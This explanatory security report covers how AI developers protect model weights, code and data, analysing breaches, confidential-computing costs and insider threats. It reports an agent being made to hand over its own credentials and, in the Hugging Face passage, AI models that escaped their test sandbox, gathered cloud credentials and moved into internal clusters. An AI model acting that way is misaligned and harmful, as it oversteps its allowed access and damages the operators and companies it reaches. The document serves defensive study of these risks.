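An AI agent is a program in which a model decides which tools to use and in what order. Like a training job, an agent needs an identity, but it takes some of its instructions from the text it reads. Anyone who can get text to the agent, for example by email, may be able to act through it. A careful calculation of reach therefore includes an arrow from every such person to the agent.

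In 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* examined Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' agents. By default, an agent ran under an identity that could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. If the retailer had deployed an agent to answer questions about delivery times, that agent could have read the complaint letters and any weights stored in the project's buckets.

The researchers built an agent that handed over its own credentials, then used those credentials outside the agent. Instructing an agent to handle only delivery times would not have protected the buckets, because the permissions belonged to the identity and worked without the agent.

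The same credentials gave access to some of Google's own restricted software, though an intruder could read much more than they could change. The agent's access token covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the identity lacked the other permissions needed to use them. Google also told the researchers that controls prevent this identity from altering Google's production software.

Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses, and changed the procedure for deploying agents. It also recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default identity's permissions, so the protection seems to depend on customers reading the documentation and acting on it.

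In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI took responsibility, saying that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes datasets. From there, the agents collected credentials for the company's cloud and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

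In the retailer's example, if opening a dataset can run code, whoever controls a project's data account can also act through the account that trains on the data. They could then read three assets instead of one, and change two.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists what the agents reached: an internal database, service credentials, production clusters and a small set of code repositories. One stored secret contained 136 keys. Some separate barriers kept the intrusion from going further. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys.

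The agents also failed to reach the hub's main production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* explains that this database accepted connections only over private links and from approved network addresses. They got into a less protected database, which held five datasets apparently connected with cybersecurity tests for AI models. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

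The network restriction worked because it was a different kind of control, one that a stolen credential could not get past. An earlier barrier would have been better still, such as keeping credentials for other systems off any machine that opens strangers' datasets.

Automated attacks make forgotten permissions more dangerous than they used to be. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion, and software working at that speed can try everything, including the one backup account that opens every storage bucket. A human intruder with only a few days might never try that account.

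### A link that shared 38 terabytes

In 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers published image-recognition models on GitHub, with a link to download them from the company's Azure cloud storage. The link gave access to the entire storage account. Wiz, a cloud security company, discovered the mistake in June 2023 and described it in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*.

Besides the models, the storage account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. Wiz found that the backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) said the two people had since left the company and that the link exposed no customer data.

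The link also let anyone change or delete files. The public models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an intruder could have replaced them with malicious ones that infected the machines of people who trusted Microsoft's repository.

The public models and the private backups were in the same storage account, and one permission covered both. Wiz says that a dedicated storage account for public files could have limited the exposure. A link that only allowed reading the model files would have prevented the exposure without moving any files.

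Microsoft lacked other safeguards besides separate storage. The link contained a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token, a signed permission that a user creates on their own computer. Azure kept no record of the token, so the storage account would have looked private to an administrator who inspected it. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. Microsoft's scanner found the link but wrongly marked it as a false alarm.

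A central regime could have helped in the Microsoft case. Azure offers another type of token that is tied to the company's identity system and lasts at most seven days. Microsoft now recommends an hour or less for any such link. Unity Catalog's temporary credentials have similar limits. The case therefore supports separating public files from private ones and controlling both through one system.

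### Breaches that took more than one kind of asset

The 2022 breach of NovelAI, a service that generates stories and images, is a rare public case in which both code and weights leaked. In a takedown notice that GitHub (2022) published that November, NovelAI's developer, Anlatan, complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code". The user's repository linked to the leaked software and included server code copied from a private repository. Anlatan listed 23 further copies of the user's repository. Another notice, reproduced in a Hugging Face discussion titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, concerns leaked NovelAI checkpoint files, which contain the weights.

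Anlatan lost both its model weights and the code that runs them, which was worse than losing either alone because together they make a working product. The names of the copied repositories suggest that someone had already adapted the product for graphics cards with little memory. The notices do not describe how the thief got in or whether one credential gave access to both the weights and the code. A separate account for the weights would have protected them if the thief stole only one credential, but not if the thief stole two.

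A hacker obtained source code, details of the training data and customer information from the music company Suno. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* reports that the customer information covered hundreds of thousands of people. The code appeared to date from 2023 and 2024. Comments in one file listed nine datasets by source, totaling about 380,000 hours, including 152,162 hours under a label that seems to refer to YouTube Music.

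This information was in the code, so stricter access controls on the recordings would not have hidden it. Record companies were suing Suno over its training data, so a description of the data was itself sensitive. A company that classifies its datasets as secret should also classify the scripts that collect them as secret.

Suno says the incident happened in November 2025. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, the company said the breach mainly involved outdated code it no longer used and compromised no sensitive personal information. That conflicts with the hacker's claim to have accessed payment information.

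Fireworks AI, which runs openly available models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that criminals first stole credentials and account and billing information. Later that month, other attackers targeted an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. They used the provider to run a program on those machines, which gave them access to internal data, invoices, datasets and other AI-related data.

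The hack also affected Fireworks' customers. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the hackers accessed AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, a maker of workplace software. *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (Bureau of AI, 2026) reports that hackers used the provider's internal credentials to access Uber's account and take drivers' personal information. According to notices in three US states, at least 7,870 people were affected.

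Fireworks had put its research machines with a different cloud provider, but those machines still provided a route to customer data. Restricting them to synthetic or public data would have exposed much less. Staff credentials that opened only one customer's account at a time would have reduced the harm to Uber and others.

Some breaches stayed within one kind of asset. In May 2026, hackers used a contaminated software development kit to steal source code and internal repositories from the French developer Mistral AI. The company said its core systems and user data were unaffected (OECD, *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, 2026). When similar code went on sale in September, Mistral denied a new breach (Amir, *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, 2026). The theft may have been limited because Mistral kept its code apart from its other assets, or because the hackers only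 wanted code.

Separating asset classes does not limit a breach within one class. In May 2026, a criminal group broke into GitHub's internal systems and offered the company's source code and about 4,000 repositories for sale. GitHub called the group's claims "directionally consistent" with its findings, according to MyBroadband's *Github hacked, bidding war for source code at R1.6 million* (2026). A company with one account for all its code, one for all its data and one for all its weights would have the same problem. In the retailer's example, each account would open one class of asset for all three projects.

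### Where to draw the boundaries

OWASP's advice on segregating development data divides the environment mainly by stage of work. OWASP gives five examples of areas in which a company can keep training data:

- a place for data obtained from outside
- the data engineering environment, where engineers collect and process it
- the training environment
- the application development environment, where some engineers need to read the data but not change it
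- the operational environment, if the live system collects training data

The company can then protect each area according to its risks. The malicious dataset at Hugging Face shows why outside data needs its own area. That area should hold no credentials or company secrets, in case a dataset runs code there, and engineers should receive only data that has been checked.

OWASP gives the training environment special attention because controls there can block threats from less protected areas, such as poisoned data. Training data, code and weights have to come together in that environment, so the company also has to limit who can affect the training job. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and deploy the instructions and settings that shape an AI agent's behaviour. Applying the same separation to training scripts would remove the path from the retailer's code account to its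 weights account.

One regime can cover all these areas. In the retailer's example, the breach would reach equally far whether one catalogue or nine systems had issued the nine accounts. The boundaries between areas hold as long as no account outside an area can act through one inside it without a check. Only a takeover of the catalogue itself would bypass them.

### Separate stores also leak

Defenders of shared storage can point out that every extra store needs someone to look after it, and that old copies and uneven rules are both dangers. If Suno's statement is accurate, the company lost code it no longer used but had not deleted. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, from 2023, reported overly broad SAS tokens, like the one in the researchers' link, in the channels that distributed Microsoft's PC Manager utility. An attacker could have replaced the program with malware. Microsoft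 has fixed the problem, but keeping PC Manager apart from the AI models had not prevented the same mistake in both places.

People can also leak an asset when its storage has no flaw. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, but no client data.

A simple calculation shows how much neglect it would take to cancel the benefit of separate accounts. Suppose nine accounts each have a 2% chance a year of falling into an intruder's hands, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%, however the company arranges permissions. The losses differ a great deal:

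| Arrangement | Chance of a break-in each year | Average number of assets lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Each account opens all nine assets | 17% | 1.5 |
| Each account opens one asset | 17% | 0.18 |
| Each account opens one asset, but poor upkeep doubles the risk | 31% | 0.36 |

The separate accounts would lose as much on average as the shared ones only if poor upkeep made each account about eight times as likely to be compromised. That seems unlikely for accounts in one well-run catalogue, but more plausible for a forgotten server that nobody has updated for years.

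The case for separate stores is weaker than the case for separate accounts. If each store has a 2% chance a year of leaking everything in it, one store with nine assets and nine stores with one asset each both lose an average of 0.18 assets a year, though the nine stores leak more often and lose fewer assets each time. Separate stores are worth having if the assets are more dangerous together than apart, as NovelAI's code and weights were, or if one asset is valuable enough to justify a much safer store of its own.

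The percentages are invented, and none of the cases provides real ones. Unit 42 and Wiz describe individual flaws they went looking for, and don't say how many well-configured platforms they examined for each flawed one. News reports are no better as a sample, because a company usually has to tell people when it loses their personal data and a thief who offers code for sale attracts attention, but a breach that stops at one worthless bucket may never become public. The cases show that a shared identity can turn a small break-in into a large one, but not how often this happens.

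A company can calculate what an intruder could reach from each account, because it knows its own permissions. It should start with the accounts that open files from outside, such as datasets, downloaded models and emails that an AI agent reads, since a malicious file can let an attacker act through the account without stealing a password.

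## What separate protection costs and whether it holds

Giving each project its own accounts takes little more than an administrator's time. Isolating model weights in their own buildings takes years of preparation, slows some kinds of training and restricts the people who work there. Whether isolation is worth these burdens depends on which attackers it would stop.

### Training across several sites

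Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, large transfers between weight enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives.

This is a problem for a developer that wants to train a model at several sites because it cannot get enough chips or power in one place. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites constantly exchange the changes they calculate to keep the copies identical. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, every exchange would send about 2 terabytes out of each site. That would take 185 days at 1 megabit per second. A courier could deliver the data on drives in a day, but a run with 50,000 exchanges would then last 137 years.

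The sites would therefore have to work alone for much longer between exchanges. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites combine their changes once a day. They concede that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule, but they keep it because they are unsure whether a long-distance link could withstand a leading state's attacks, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. They might relax the rule if someone showed that a link could withstand such attacks.

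### Vetting staff and restricting their work

An enclosure reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, so security depends more on each of them. Under the SL5 draft, staff need the highest of five clearance levels to enter the protected areas unescorted. The company would interview them and their references, monitor them intensively and restrict what they do after they leave the job.

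Thiergart and colleagues call this vetting the closest a private company can feasibly come to government clearance, but doubt that it is enough. A state has years to recruit or plant an employee, and an ordinary employer cannot consult intelligence files. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. A company acting alone may therefore be unable to reach the top level of security, however much it spends.

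RAND's experts on protecting know-how disagreed most about measures that hamper research and collaboration. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts generally agreed that strong security was both necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned soundproofing and shielded rooms, while those from intelligence agencies mostly considered them essential for protection against states.

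More expert opinion is unlikely to settle this, because the answer depends on how much a particular secret is worth and who wants it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity for know-how than for weights. A developer that can adopt only one strict measure would probably lose less research time by isolating its weights than by dividing its researchers into compartments.

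### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is a cheaper kind of separation. The company stays on a shared platform but runs its program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware prevents the platform operator's software from reading or altering. This keeps the operator from reading the data and weights, even while the program is using them.

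A company could use a TEE to run a model on rented computers as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights before uploading them, and keeps the key in a service that it controls.
2. The rented machine starts the company's program in a TEE. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the operator's software never has.
3. The processor produces an attestation report, which contains a fingerprint of the program and details of the machine. It signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the calculation, produces a report of its own.
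4. The company's key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

The catalogue in the retailer's example checks only which account is requesting the weights, while the key service also checks which program will use them. An intruder who stole the account's credentials would get only an encrypted file. The hardware does not check whether the program is safe, though. If the approved program contains an instruction to send the weights elsewhere, the TEE will run it, so someone still has to review the code.

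Cryptographers can also compute on data without decrypting it, which would remove the need to trust the hardware. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note that this can be up to 10,000 times slower, which rules it out for large language models.

### How much confidential computing slows a model

Chrapek and colleagues found that confidential computing reduced language models' throughput by 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on the same type of chip. The paper reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as percentages of the slower, confidential speed. Measured against the ordinary speed, the models lost 15% and 17% of their throughput.

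Software may explain much of the difference between such results. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200 on one machine, changing only whether confidential mode was on. With that mode on, a well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its output, while one running standard software could lose 30–40%.

They traced the cost to communication. In one test, the software sent the GPU about 185 instructions for each step of output, and each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted channel:

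185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In confidential mode, a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds took 6.8. In a simplified test, confidential mode made a step take 2.4 times as long as normal, but only 4% longer when the researchers bundled all of the step's instructions together. The calculations inside the GPU hardly slowed down.

Training needs more communication, because GPUs have to combine their changes to the weights at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which n GPUs pass pieces of these changes around a ring in 2(n − 1) rounds. In confidential mode, the sender has to encrypt each piece and the receiver has to decrypt and check it, so the work grows with the number of GPUs.

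| Study | Task | Measured cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Running models on an H100 | 4–8% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | Running models on an H100 | 15–17% less output; 22–28% longer wait for the first word |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running models on B200s, well-configured software | About 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Running a model on one B200, standard software | 34–39% less output |
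| Lee and colleagues | Training on four GPUs | 8.7 times as long on average; for one large model, 41.6 times, or 3 times after tuning |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 11–13% longer; 24% longer with 8-bit numbers |

The two training studies used different models and software, and probably different chips, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks low. But they explain where the time goes, and their unflattering results with standard software make the low figures more believable.

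The overhead of running a finished model now seems acceptable. Wang and colleagues advise starting with 15–25% more capacity, and a team willing to tune its software may need less. These tests can't settle whether the overhead is acceptable for training the largest models, because the B200 results come from eight GPUs in one machine and large runs use thousands of GPUs in many machines. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct route from a GPU to the network, so data for another machine has to pass through the main processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay this adds.

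Researchers also lose some of their tools. Nvidia turns off detailed GPU timing and profiling in confidential mode because they could reveal protected data. Engineers use those tools to find out why a run is slow. A more basic conflict is that an attestation report describes a program as it starts, so it doesn't cover code that a researcher adds by typing new commands during the run.

Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, propose running the researcher's commands in a separate area that holds only references to the data. A trusted program works on the data itself and releases only the results that the data owner's policy permits, using information-flow rules like Denning's. This design added less than 5% to the running time for fine-tuning and less than 17% for data analysis. Those figures exclude any time a researcher spends waiting for permission to see an intermediate result, which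 could add much more.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to let a company use a machine without trusting its operator, but the operator's staff can open the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for less than $1,000 that observes data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. With it, they recovered the key used to authenticate an Intel machine's attestation reports, even though Intel's system rated the machine as fully trusted and up to date. They could then forge those reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running the workload without any protection.

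Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their products' security guarantees. Nvidia likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks on its GPUs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A fix would require changes to the processor's encryption hardware, so Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, thinks it unrealistic to wait for one.

Sakurai instead suggests checking who looks after the machine. The organisation that owns it would sign a certificate for the processor's unique identity number, and a customer would check this certificate along with the attestation report. The check takes only about five milliseconds. It would stop an outsider from passing off a home computer as one in a guarded data centre, but it gives no protection if the attacker is the organisation that signed the certificate, which is the case confidential computing was supposed to cover.

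Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The trustworthiness of the processors' attestation reports depends on that secret.

The SL5 draft therefore calls for more than current chips provide. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection of the GPU's memory depends partly on the TEE in the main processor, so a flaw in one company's product can undermine another's. Thiergart and colleagues want GPUs that can block access on their own and resist tampering. Chipmakers need years to design such features, so a developer that wants them by 2028 has to request them while the chips are still being designed.

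Confidential computing is still useful against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who has no access to the building, but it does not replace guards, cameras and locked racks.

### Can a company protect its weights from its cloud provider?

Anthropic rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop or sell AI of their own. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this arrangement broke Anthropic's own security policy. The policy promised strong protection for the weights against most attackers, and listed "corporate espionage teams" among them. Habryka reasoned that:

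1. Anthropic's weights are in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
3. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights.
4. Anthropic therefore could not stop a corporate espionage team at one of its own suppliers.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including the cloud, and has made no exceptions, but would not discuss particular suppliers. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy did not cover this threat, because it excluded "sophisticated insiders" and that term could include people at other companies.

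Much of the argument was then about the meaning of "insider". Habryka thought readers would take it to mean Anthropic's own employees. But the policy defines insiders by their access to systems that process the weights. Read literally, that might cover thousands of people who work in data centres, and Anthropic would then be promising much less than it seemed to. Karnofsky had in mind a smaller group, with authorised access to the weights themselves. A data centre manager without that authorisation would not be an insider on his reading, so Anthropic's promise would apply and its defences would have to work against the manager. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to take the weights, but he was not confident. He said he would push for clearer wording.

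Another commenter defended the cloud companies' technology. Amazon's Nitro system, which runs its cloud servers, gives no employee, however senior, a way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka answered that controls on staff accounts don't determine what a team could do with unlimited time and access to the hardware. He also cited an Anthropic paper on how to protect a model on such machines, which he took to imply that most data centres did not yet meet that standard.

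Chuang and colleagues' work supports Habryka's general point that people with physical access can defeat hardware protections. But they attacked Intel's and AMD's TEEs, so their results don't show that anyone could defeat Nitro. The two sides also had different attackers in mind. Good cloud security can probably stop a technician acting alone, but it is much harder to stop a company whose executives control the guards, the cameras and the logs.

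Nobody in the discussion thought such a theft likely. Habryka estimated about a 6% chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. One critic replied that getting caught would harm Microsoft far more than the theft could benefit it. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks.

A developer that rents its computers cannot rule out theft by the data centre's owner, and its security policy should say so. The developer can still limit what the owner could take. Each extra data centre gives more people physical access to the machines, so the developer could put only its released models on many companies' clouds and keep an unreleased model at one or two sites, with its own guards or inspectors. The retailer's model would be of little use to Amazon, so the risk is too small to justify any of these measures.

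### How much distillation reduces the value of guarding weights

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing any files by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. AI developers commonly distil their own models, but most companies that sell access to a model forbid customers from using it to build a competitor.

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid their location behind resellers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.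 The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone is weak evidence, because even 100 billion tokens would be less than 1% of a 15-trillion-token training set. A small amount of carefully chosen material can matter a lot late in training, when a model learns to reason or write code, but the companies still needed their own data, chips and engineers for the rest.

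An egress limit cannot prevent distillation, because the answers leave through a channel that the developer opened for its customers. The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and exchange information with cloud companies and resellers, since the distillers spread their requests among many providers. They also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could harm honest customers whom the developer suspects by mistake, and they might never find out why their results got worse.

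Distillation does weaken the commercial case for guarding the weights of a model that anyone can query. If a rival can get close to its performance by buying answers, the file itself is worth less to steal. Four reasons to guard it remain:

- A thief gets the whole model at once. A distiller gets an imperfect copy of the abilities it asked about, and has to pay for the queries and the training.
- The developer can close a distiller's accounts, but cannot take back a stolen file.
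- The developer's filters apply to every answer that a distiller collects, but not to a stolen copy.
- Outsiders cannot query a model that the developer has not released.

Distillation therefore makes an enclosure less valuable for protecting profits from a public model, but it does little to weaken the case for protecting dangerous or unreleased models. A rival who distills a model still gets no direct access to its source code or training data, although some of the data may appear in the model's answers.

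### Which measurements would settle the matter

A control pays for itself if:

d × L > C

A control is worth its yearly cost if that cost is no more than the loss from a theft multiplied by the reduction in the yearly chance of one. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on research, a weight enclave wastes 3% of that, and a theft would cost the developer $3 billion. The enclave costs $60 million a year, so it has to lower the yearly chance of theft by at least 2 percentage points to be worthwhile for the developer. If a theft would also do $27 billion of harm to other people, a reduction of 0.2 points would be enough to justify the enclave for society as a whole. Governments therefore have a reason to take an interest, since the enclave could be worthwhile for society but not for the developer.

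These numbers are invented because companies have not published real ones. The time researchers lose to the controls would be easier to measure than whether the protection holds. A developer could introduce one control at a time, to some teams before others, and compare how long each team takes to get from a proposed experiment to a result. Its systems already record how often people ask for access and how long they wait. Separate figures for each control would be more useful than a total, because two-party approval might take an hour a week while a ban on interactive code takes a day.

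A developer could measure the benefit by hiring independent testers to attack its system with and without the enclosure. The testers should start from the same position each time, such as one engineer's stolen account, and record which assets they reach, how long it takes and when the defenders notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend such tests for each compartment from ISL4 upwards. The results would be more informative than the expert ratings on which RAND based its levels, though a hired team cannot imitate a state that spends years on one target.

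Engineers could train the same model at one site and at several sites that exchange updates only once a day, then compare the results. They could also measure how confidential training performs on hundreds of machines instead of one. For distillation, a laboratory could train two copies of a model, only one of them on a rival's answers, and measure how much of the gap to the rival those answers close.
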